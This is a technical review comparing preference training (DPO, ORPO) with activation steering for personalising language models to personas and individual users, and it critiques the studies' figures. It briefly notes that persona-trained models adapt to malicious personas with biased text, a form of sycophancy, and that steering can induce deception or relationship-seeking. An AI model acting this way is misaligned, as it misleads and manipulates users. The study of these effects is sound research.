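When the training data includes personas, the preference pairs no longer conflict, and the model learns to favour short answers when a persona asks for brevity. This also lets a model trained only on the personas behind chosen answers serve those behind rejected answers, because the persona behind a rejected answer to one question often resembles the persona behind a chosen answer to another.

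The experiment supports this account less firmly than the averages suggest. The larger gain for rejected-answer personas comes entirely from the Helpful and Harmless data. Without that dataset, the averages are 18.2 for chosen-answer personas and 17.5 for the others. The scores are also relative, so they do not show that plain DPO failed outright. Even with rejected-answer personas, plain DPO won or tied about 51% of the comparisons on personalisation. The 66% average improvement reported for these personas in the paper's introduction appears to be the share of untied comparisons that the persona-trained model won, where 50% would mean no improvement.

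*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) shows more clearly that plain DPO fits minority preferences poorly. It divided ten annotators into a majority and a minority group. A 6-billion-parameter model trained with plain DPO and given no information about the user ranked pairs correctly 74.8% of the time for the majority and 25.1% for the minority.

Training can also include reversed pairs, in which the rejected answer becomes the chosen one when its persona is in the prompt. When Balepur and colleagues trained DPO on rejected answers, the combined score was usually below zero, which means worse results than with no personas. A user can prefer the rejected answer to the chosen one and still want something better than either. Reversing the pair also trains the model towards the faults that led most annotators to reject that answer.

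### Pairs for persona dialogue

In persona dialogue, the model plays a character described by a list of facts, such as "I have a dog named pedro", and its replies must be consistent with them. *Persona-Aware Alignment Framework for Personalized Dialogue Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called PAL. It starts with SFT on two tasks: choosing the fact most relevant to the conversation and writing the reply. It then applies DPO to about 6,500 examples from the Persona-Chat dataset. The chosen answer is the human-written reply, and the rejected answer is one the fine-tuned model wrote without seeing the persona. The finished model selects a relevant fact before it replies.

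The main measure is a consistency score. A classifier gives each reply +1 for every persona fact the reply supports, −1 for every fact it contradicts and 0 for the rest. BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L both measure word overlap with the human reply. The table shows how Llama 3.1 8B scored when the researchers removed parts of the method.

| Training | Consistency | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then DPO (PAL) | 0.909 | 25.1 | 23.9 |
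| SFT only | 0.641 | 22.0 | 23.8 |
| SFT, then imitation of the chosen replies | 0.442 | 19.3 | 17.0 |
| DPO only | 0.625 | 5.6 | 5.8 |

DPO raised consistency by 0.27 and hardly changed the overlap with human replies. Training the model further to imitate the same chosen replies lowered consistency, so the improvement came from the contrast between chosen and rejected replies. DPO applied directly to the base model produced text with little resemblance to the human replies. PAL also scored higher than several other ways of adapting the same model, the best of which reached 0.694. It scored slightly higher than GPT-3.5 with two examples in its prompt, which reached 0.884.

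The consistency score rewards mentioning a persona fact whether or not the conversation calls for it. In one example, the other speaker says that many doctors live in Florida. PAL replies that it loves Florida, has a dog named pedro, and would like to know if the other speaker has a pet, although the speaker had talked about owning a dog two turns earlier. The classifier gave this reply a point and both human raters gave it full marks. The researchers also used the consistency score to decide when to stop DPO training, which favours PAL on that measure. On a version of the dataset with reworded persona facts, PAL's consistency score fell to 0.625. Human raters gave PAL 2.82 out of 3 for consistency, against 2.69 for a simpler form of fine-tuning and 2.28 for the original model. They rated PAL and the original model equally for coherence. The raters did not assess the version without DPO,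 so the evidence for DPO's contribution comes from automatic measures.

Smaller sets of pairs may also be enough. *PersonaArena* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,228 role-play examples and then applied DPO to 665 pairs. The resulting model improved on unseen scenarios. *GRAVITY* (2025) compared SFT with DPO on synthetic data about users' interests, values and personality. DPO produced the larger gains in personalisation, as judged by GPT-4o.

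In *PersoDPO*, Afzoon, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) built preference pairs entirely from model-written answers. Six language models answered 1,500 prompts from FoCus, a dataset of conversations with persona facts. Four automatic metrics scored each answer for coherence and fit with the persona, and answers with the correct length and format earned a bonus. The researchers paired answers whose total scores clearly differed, which produced about 9,000 pairs. They used these to train a Qwen2 model that they describe as having 5 billion parameters, and tested it on 1,000 new prompts with the same four metrics.

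| Model | Coherence (UniEval) | Persona consistency | Utterance entailment | Persona distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 0.55 | −0.22 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Plain DPO | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| PersoDPO | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

Higher is better in every column. PersoDPO beat plain DPO on three of the four metrics, but the plain DPO model was trained on pairs that contrasted answers in the required format with answers in an invalid one, so it learned formatting and not the persona. The comparison shows that pairs about persona fit teach persona fit better than pairs about format do, but not whether weighting pairs by their scores improves on DPO. The results also lack an untrained version of the same Qwen2 model, so they don't show how much the training added.

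Two details in the paper look like errors. The plain DPO model's coherence score has a mean of 0.98 and a spread of 0.49. If the spread is a standard deviation, one of these figures must be wrong, because a mean of 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1 allows a standard deviation of at most 0.14. The loss as printed also has no reference model, and minimising it would make the chosen answer less likely relative to the rejected one. The formula is probably a misprint, since the trained model improved on the metrics.

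### Working out what the user wants

Users rarely write a description of themselves, so a system may have to work from their past behaviour. *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AlignX, a dataset built for this purpose with 1.3 million examples, mostly from Reddit. Each example consists of a post, a preferred and a less preferred reply, and evidence about the user. The evidence can be 16 earlier comments, 16 earlier choices between replies, or a written description. The dataset also records the user's preferences on 90 dimensions as positive, negative or neutral.

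They used DPO in two ways. In-context alignment puts the evidence directly into the prompt. Preference-bridged alignment first has another language model convert the evidence into preferences on the 90 dimensions, then gives the policy a short summary such as "High Neuroticism, Detailed communication style". The table shows reward accuracy after training on the full dataset.

| Evidence about the user | In-context | Preference-bridged |
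|---|---|---|
| Earlier comments | 59.6% | 57.8% |
| Earlier choices | 58.5% | 59.7% |
| Written description | 91.4% | 88.5% |
| All three | 75.2% | 71.1% |
| Recorded preferences | – | 91.4% |

The preference-bridged model's accuracy rose from 71.1% to 91.4% when recorded preferences replaced inferred ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is in inferring preferences, and that the model can follow them once it has them. The in-context model's results support this, since adding past behaviour to the written description made it less accurate.

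However, the persona descriptions are unusually informative. A language model wrote them by comparing the preferred and less preferred replies, so they summarise the difference that the policy then has to detect. The recorded preferences come from the same comparison. The 91% score therefore shows how well the policy follows a description of the right answer. A description that a real user wrote in advance would include less information about that answer.

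The scores are also a poor measure of plain prompting, because reward accuracy here compares each model's margin with that of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Other untrained models scored close to 50%, which means they favoured the preferred replies about as strongly as Llama did. GPT-4's comparisons of generated answers are more informative. After training on 7% of the data, the in-context model beat Llama in 60% of untied comparisons, and the preference-bridged model did so in 52%. With 400 test examples, 52% is indistinguishable from an even result. The study has no plain DPO or ORPO baseline.

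A reversal test gives better evidence that the models use the persona. The researchers inverted the preferences in the user evidence and swapped the preferred and less preferred replies. The in-context model reversed its ranking in 37% of cases and the preference-bridged model in 51%, compared with 3% to 8% for untrained models. More training data had mixed effects. On Jang and colleagues' style preferences, which were not part of the training, using the full dataset lowered the in-context model's accuracy from 76.5% to 63.3% and raised the preference-bridged model's from 76.6% to 81.7%.

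In *WikiPersonas*, Tang, Akyürek and colleagues (2025) asked whether a small model performs better when it writes out what it infers about the user. They created 50 personas based on famous people, each with 100 training pairs and 100 test pairs. Half the questions were ones the person might ask, and half were ones that people with different politics, diets or other commitments would want answered differently. The researchers trained one model on all the personas with DPO and varied what they added to the prompt: nothing, an arbitrary tag, a few of the user's preferred answers, or a description inferred from those answers.

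The small model, Zephyr, inferred personas poorly. Its descriptions shared 23% of their words with accurate descriptions of the right person and 22% with those of a random other person. For GPT-4, the figures were 29% and 26%. Even so, on personas absent from training, the policy ranked answers better with Zephyr's descriptions than with the raw examples, and better still with GPT-4's. The descriptions were less than half as long as the examples. Giving the policy an arbitrary tag worked about as well as giving it no information, which agrees with the poor results for user IDs in the study by Dong and colleagues.

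Writing the persona into the prompt has a practical advantage over training a separate model for each person, because the developer can leave the persona out. With a persona in the prompt, the WikiPersonas model did worse on reasoning questions for every persona the researchers examined. Without one, it scored close to the original model. A system could therefore omit the persona when a question has one correct answer.

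### ORPO in this arrangement

*Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO and ORPO when preferences are written into the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo wrote three different preference descriptions for each of about 66,000 instructions, and an answer to suit each description. The descriptions went into the system message, a part of the prompt that sets general instructions. In each preference pair, the chosen answer matches the description in the prompt, and the rejected answer was written for the same instruction but a different description. This is a cleaner contrast than PAL's, because the same model wrote both answers.

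Janus is a version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned on these data. Its DPO version started from a model fine-tuned on a third of the answers. GPT-4 Turbo graded the answers to 921 test prompts on a scale from 1 to 5, using a scoring guide specific to each prompt.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 3.93 |
| SFT on generally helpful answers, no descriptions | 3.88 |
| SFT on tailored answers, no descriptions | 4.01 |
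| SFT on tailored answers with descriptions | 4.17 |
| SFT on a third of the tailored answers, with descriptions | 4.14 |
| The same, then DPO | 4.24 |
| ORPO | 4.18 |

DPO scored 0.06 points higher than ORPO on average, but ORPO was ahead on two of the five test sets, so the evidence for a real difference is weak. Both scored close to SFT on the full data, as ORPO did in the summarisation experiments. Adding the descriptions to the training prompts while keeping the tailored answers raised the score by 0.16, more than DPO's gain of 0.10 over its starting model.

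The test also seems only loosely related to personalisation. When Lee and colleagues removed the descriptions from the test prompts, Janus's score fell only slightly, even though the judge still graded each answer against the removed description. A high score evidently depends largely on general quality, so the test can show little of any difference in persona fit between DPO and ORPO.

*GAPO* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists DPO, ORPO and two related methods as baselines and describes them partly in terms of role-play. The paper's tasks are product descriptions and formatting instructions, so the results have no bearing on personas. The comparison on Janus is therefore the only evidence for a developer choosing between DPO and ORPO when the persona is written into the prompt.

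### Persona text or preference training

*Whose Boat Does it Float?* allows a rough estimate of how much the persona text in the prompt contributes. It compares a persona-trained model with plain DPO, which received no persona in one set of comparisons and the same persona as the persona-trained model in another. The table shows the share of untied comparisons that the persona-trained model won on personalisation, for personas behind chosen answers retrieved from similar prompts.

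| Dataset | Plain DPO without the persona | Plain DPO with the persona |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 88% | 66% |
| Helpful and Harmless | 74% | 55% |
| Mnemonic | 87% | 62% |

The average lead over 50% shrinks from 33 percentage points to 11 when both models have the persona in their prompts. Most of the apparent benefit of persona training therefore comes from having the persona text in the prompt.

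Training still contributes, and DPO seems to contribute more than SFT. Balepur and colleagues tested each method against an untrained model without personas, comparing only answers with the same number of sentences to control for length. On BeaverTails, prompting with a persona and a few examples won 77% of untied comparisons, SFT with personas won 53%, and DPO with personas won 97%. On Mnemonic, the figures were 59%, 73% and 93%.

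Tang and colleagues tested models with and without persona training, each with and without persona text in the prompt. Their general DPO model was Zephyr. The persona-trained model was not trained on the test personas, and GPT-4 wrote the descriptions. Each percentage is one combination's average win rate against the other three, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| | No persona in the prompt | Persona in the prompt |
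|---|---|---|
| General DPO | 48% | 42% |
| Persona DPO | 47% | 63% |

Neither the persona text nor the persona training helped alone. When the persona-trained model had a persona in its prompt, its answers beat the ones it gave without a persona in 68% of comparisons. It also beat the general model given the same persona in 58% of comparisons, but this result is less conclusive because each figure comes from about 100 questions and has a standard error of around 5 points. Zephyr also dates from 2023, and newer models follow written instructions more reliably, which probably makes the persona text more useful by itself and leaves less for training to add.

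### Judge models and invented users

Nearly all these results rely on a language model to judge what a described person would like. Prometheus matched the averaged ratings of two of the paper's authors in 62% of 50 comparisons, where random guessing among win, tie and loss would give 33%. That is good enough to detect a large difference, but a lead of a few points could reflect the judge model's bias. The problem is greater when one model fills several roles. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the descriptions and training answers for Janus and then graded the results, so a high score may partly reward resembling GPT-4 Turbo's writing. In WikiPersonas, GPT-4 helped to select the famous people, wrote their questions, decided which answers they would prefer and judged the final models. Human annotators agreed with its preference labels 78% of the time, but the famous people themselves were not consulted.

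The users in AlignX are composites. Li, Guan and colleagues built each user's history by searching Reddit for comments whose scores on the 90 dimensions resembled those of the preferred reply, and the comments did not have to come from one person. Like other simulated users, these composites are more consistent than real people, and each history agrees with the preference that the model has to predict. Accuracy may therefore be lower for real users than the roughly 60% achieved on these histories.

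Synthetic personas are also nearly always relevant to the question, whereas a real profile may not be. Balepur and colleagues found that their model could also adapt to irrelevant or malicious personas, producing inaccurate or biased text. They regard this as a form of sycophancy and suggest training the model to ignore some personas.

The most direct evidence comes from their small study, in which eight students wrote 144 personas and rated the answers that the persona-trained model and plain DPO gave to those personas. On questions from BeaverTails, the students found the persona-trained model's answers significantly more personalised, and both models answered the questions well. On the Helpful and Harmless questions, the persona-trained model was only slightly more personalised and answered the questions slightly less well.

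## Preference training compared with activation steering

A developer can also give a model a persona without training it. Activation steering works on the model's activations, the lists of several thousand numbers per token that each layer passes to the next. To make a steering vector for the blunt user, the developer runs the model over matching blunt and cheerful answers, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts the cheerful average from the blunt one. While the model writes a new answer, a program adds this vector v to the activation h at the same layer:

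h′ = h + alpha × v

Alpha sets the strength, and a negative alpha pushes the answer towards the cheerful style. The weights do not change, so an alpha of zero gives back the original model.

Steering can use the same contrasting pairs as DPO, but it estimates a single direction, while even a small LoRA adapter has millions of trainable parameters. Steering therefore has less capacity to overfit a user's few examples. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *FleetPilot* that adapters trained on a handful of interactions are unstable and need retraining whenever the user's tastes change. A steering vector also takes up only a few kilobytes, and the developer can adjust its strength at any time.

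However, a single fixed direction is limited in what it can express. In *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025), steering vectors built from 1,000 UltraFeedback examples lowered a preference loss from 6.99 to 5.39, a much smaller reduction than a trained adapter achieved. That test used general preferences, which probably vary more from prompt to prompt than one persona's style does.

### Individual questionnaire answers

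*Personality Alignment of Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yang and Zhang, 2024) compared activation steering with DPO on real people's personality questionnaires. Its dataset, PAPI, contains the answers of 307,313 volunteers to the 120-statement and 300-statement versions of the IPIP-NEO. For each of 300 representative people, each method was fitted to the person's answers on the short version and tested on predicting their answers on the long one. The long version contains every statement in the short one, so up to 40% of the test may repeat training items.

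Their steering method, Personality Activation Search (PAS), shows the model each statement followed by "Yes" or "No". It trains a small classifier on each attention head (one of the parallel components within a layer) to tell the two answers apart. PAS then steers the 24 heads with the most accurate classifiers and searches for the alpha between 0 and 10 that gives the lowest error.

The DPO baseline trained a separate QLoRA adapter for each person. The chosen answer was the person's own and the rejected answer was its opposite, so if the person answered "Very Accurate", the rejected answer was "Very Inaccurate". The training data excluded neutral answers because they have no opposite. The PPO baseline used the negative distance between the model's answer and the person's as its reward, without a reward model.

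The error score is the average distance between the model's answers and the person's on the five-point scale, added up over the five traits. Lower is better.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| PAS | 4.41 | 4.74 |
| Full fine-tuning | 4.89 | – |
| QLoRA fine-tuning | 5.04 | – |
| The person's answers in the prompt | 5.96 | 5.21 |
| A personality description in the prompt | 7.03 | 7.12 |
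| DPO | 7.45 | 7.21 |
| PPO | 7.62 | 7.54 |

Zhu and colleagues report that PAS needed a fifth of DPO's computing time and a sixth of PPO's.

DPO's score of 7.45 is an average error of 1.49 points per statement. If a person's answers were spread evenly over the five options, a model that always answered "neutral" would be off by 1.2 points on average and score 6.0. The DPO models therefore seem to have learned very little about the people they were meant to imitate.

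The choice of pairs explains some of this. No pair contrasts "very" with "moderately", or either of them with "neutral", so DPO gets no direct evidence about how strongly a person agrees. Using each of the other four answers as a rejected answer would have provided four times as many pairs and kept the neutral answers. But a model that learned only whether the person agreed, and guessed the strength, would still score about 3.5 under the same assumption of evenly spread answers. That would beat PAS, so the choice of pairs cannot be the whole problem.

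The training settings seem a more likely cause of DPO's failure. Each DPO run took 250 steps of 16 pairs, or 4,000 pairs drawn from at most 120 different ones. Each pair therefore appeared at least 33 times, with labels that never conflicted and a learning rate ten times the one in the BAPO study. Under these conditions, DPO's loss keeps rewarding further drift. PPO did no better with a much lower learning rate and a reward that covered neutral answers, so the two baselines may have failed for different reasons.

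Replacing DPO with ordinary QLoRA fine-tuning removes 2.41 of the 3.04 points between DPO and PAS on the 8B model. Most of the apparent advantage of steering over training therefore comes from the weakness of this particular DPO baseline. The tuning was also uneven, since PAS used a search for the best alpha while DPO used one configuration for everybody. It is unclear from the published description whether that search used only the 120 training answers. The number of heads hardly affected the result; the other three choices tested scored between 4.47 and 4.82.

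In a second test, the models wrote short scenes about how they would behave, and GPT-4o judged which scene fitted the person better. PAS won 43% of comparisons with LoRA fine-tuning and lost 24%. One published example casts doubt on GPT-4o's judgements. The person was neutral about the statement "Try to follow the rules", but GPT-4o gave a rating of perfectly aligned to a scene in which the PAS model described urging friends not to leave the marked path at a festival.

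Five human evaluators also filled in the questionnaire and compared a 70B model steered towards their own profile with the original model. They preferred the steered answers in 38% of comparisons and the original answers in 31%, and called the other 31% ties. Matching a person's questionnaire answers therefore brought only a small benefit on everyday questions.

### Writing style from a user's own texts

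Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the same pairs of texts for DPO and steering in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*. Each pair contained a text from a user's history and a style-neutral version that GPT-3.5 wrote from the same input. Their steering method, StyleVector, averages the difference in activations between the user's texts and the neutral ones. For DPO, the user's text was the chosen answer and the neutral text the rejected one, and each user had a separate rank-8 LoRA adapter. All methods used Llama-2-7B-chat, a model from 2023.

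The table gives ROUGE-L scores for overlap with what the user really wrote.

| Task | Average texts per user | No personalisation | SFT | DPO | StyleVector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 120 | 0.206 | 0.204 | 0.202 | 0.206 |
| Reddit posts | 50 | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.128 | 0.136 |
| Product reviews | 34 | 0.138 | 0.136 | 0.132 | 0.145 |
| News headlines | 287 | 0.040 | 0.041 | 0.040 | 0.041 |
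| Scholarly titles | 90 | 0.109 | 0.110 | 0.105 | 0.137 |
| Tweets | 18 | 0.251 | 0.234 | 0.220 | 0.283 |

DPO scored below SFT on all six tasks and below the unpersonalised model on five. Its largest drop was on tweets, where users had the fewest texts. METEOR scores follow a similar pattern, apart from a DPO score of 0.7910 for headlines. This is probably a misprint for 0.0791, since the other methods scored about 0.08 on that task.

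The DPO models started from the chat model, without the SFT stage that Rafailov and colleagues recommend when the chosen answers come from another source. Zhang and colleagues chose the steering layer and strength for each task on validation data, but they describe no such search for DPO's beta or learning rate. A tuned DPO baseline with an SFT stage might have matched SFT, but SFT beat the unpersonalised model on only three tasks, and by very little.

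Each pair also contrasts a human-written text with a machine-written one, the same flaw that affected Jin and colleagues' DPO baseline. A steering vector can capture that difference as easily as an adapter can. A classifier separated users' texts from the neutral ones well at every layer, but it would do so even if all users wrote alike. The vectors do seem to capture some personal traits, because they form clusters of users with recognisable habits, such as starting headlines with a number. Steering with another user's vector would show how much of the gain depends on the individual.

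StyleVector took 10.3 seconds to answer a headline request and 15.6 seconds for an abstract, although real headlines average about 10 words and abstracts about 144. The model was probably writing much more than a headline, which would also explain the very low overlap in the headline scores. If so, some of the gain on scholarly titles could come from shorter or better-formatted output rather than from the user's style.

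The storage savings are more certain. Each adapter takes 17 MB and each vector 0.01 MB, so a million users would need 17 TB of adapters or 10 GB of vectors. Preparing a model for one writer of abstracts took 132 seconds with SFT and 27 seconds with StyleVector. The 27 seconds works out to less than a quarter of a second per abstract, so it probably leaves out the time GPT-3.5 spent writing the neutral versions. The only adapters Zhang and colleagues measured were trained with SFT. A DPO adapter of the same rank is the same size but takes longer to train, because each pair has two answers.

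Du and colleagues later compared StyleVector with per-user adapters trained by ordinary fine-tuning, including examples of the user's earlier work in every prompt. The adapters scored higher on headlines, with a ROUGE-L of 0.161 against 0.154, and the two were close on abstracts, at 0.215 and 0.218. Prompting with the examples alone scored about 0.151 and 0.215, so the vector added little. Du and colleagues' own method scored highest, at 0.167 and 0.231. It processes the same user text twice, once after the user's other writing and once after other people's, which removes the contrast between human and machine text. It also selects the vectors most relevant to each request. The experiment included no DPO adapters.

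### How much data a user provides

The tweet histories contain roughly 300 words per user, and the abstract histories about 17,000. *Open Character Training* (2025) used about 6 million tokens of DPO data for each combination of model and persona. A teacher model playing the character wrote the chosen answers, and the loss included a KL penalty and an imitation term. DPO's poor results with individual users are therefore weak evidence about how well it works for a character when a developer can generate the training data.

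Steering also needs examples. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, conclude that about ten examples are enough to find a direction, and that a hundred or more reduce noise and allow stronger steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that vectors stabilised with fewer examples for behaviours that responded well to steering, because the activation differences from individual examples pointed in similar directions. When the examples come from a user's history, some of the text may reflect the topic more than the user. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SteerX*, improved two steering methods by isolating the parts of the history that express a preference.

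### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

In a paper also known as *What Can We Actually Steer?*, Bas and Novak tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B, from punctuation habits to impersonations of famous scientists. GPT-4.1 scored how clearly each answer showed the target behaviour, from 0 to 100. Bas and Novak list fine-tuning as one of three approaches but name no fine-tuning method and report no results for it, so the study only compares steering with prompting.

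| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

They explain the pattern by saying that steering can shift a disposition, for example by making a model more anxious, but cannot supply knowledge such as Marie Curie's biography. Steering every behaviour at the same layer may have contributed, as other layers might suit the weaker categories better.

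Steering also reduced average coherence from about 88 to 49 and relevance to the question from about 80 to 44. These averages cover all trials, and the search included strengths up to 20, at which the text broke down. If those trials are in the averages, the drops are smaller at a sensible strength. Even so, a steered model with a high trait score may still be unusable.

*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with other methods on the same model. The target was an emotion such as anger or joy, which is narrower than a persona. GPT-4o identified the emotion in the model's free-text responses, and the model also answered a multiple-choice question about its own emotion.

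| Method | Target emotion in free text | Correct self-report | Coherence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction with examples | 87.3% | 100% | 4.3 |
| Instruction only | 77.5% | 100% | 4.6 |
| Steering at two middle layers | 74.6% | 98.6% | 3.8 |
| SFT | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.3 |
| DPO | 57.8% | 34.0% | 3.8 |

Steering all layers more strongly raised the free-text score to 92.4%, but coherence fell to 1.7. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tried many settings for each family of methods and reported representative results, so DPO had more tuning here than in the other two studies. However, the DPO model trained for 128 steps on social texts labelled by emotion, while the SFT model trained for 2,048 steps on everyday sentences rewritten in an emotional tone. The rewritten sentences come with neutral versions, so they would have made cleaner preference pairs. The 16-point gap between SFT and DPO therefore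 reflects the data and the length of training as well as the loss.

Imitation did better than DPO in all three of these comparisons, by a wide margin on questionnaires and emotions and a smaller one on writing style. ORPO at its usual lambda is mostly imitation, so it would probably have been a stronger baseline than DPO in these settings. None of the three studies includes it, however, so they don't show how it compares with steering on the same personalised data.

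### Steering vectors and preference losses together

Preference losses and steering vectors can be combined. Bidirectional Preference Optimization (BiPO) trains a steering vector with a version of the DPO loss. The steered model is the policy and the unsteered model is the reference, so training changes only the vector. The loss randomly reverses the vector's sign so that subtracting the vector produces the opposite behaviour. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) used BiPO with a beta of 0.1 to increase or decrease relationship-seeking behaviour towards users in Llama 3.1 models. For a user with few texts, BiPO would keep DPO's objective but fit far fewer values.

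Steering can also supply better training examples. *VSPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a vector from 200 contrasting pairs and uses it to generate answers at several strengths during reinforcement learning. The reward combines correctness with steering strength, and the update applies to the unsteered model, which gradually learns to behave that way without the vector. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, this raised a score for expert-level explanation from 26.3 to 64.3, compared with 45.0 for SFT on a teacher model's answers. The baselines include neither DPO nor ORPO; the similarly named SDPO is a self-distillation method. Steered answers could also help DPO when the reference model seldom writes in the persona's style, by providing examples of that style for the preference pairs.
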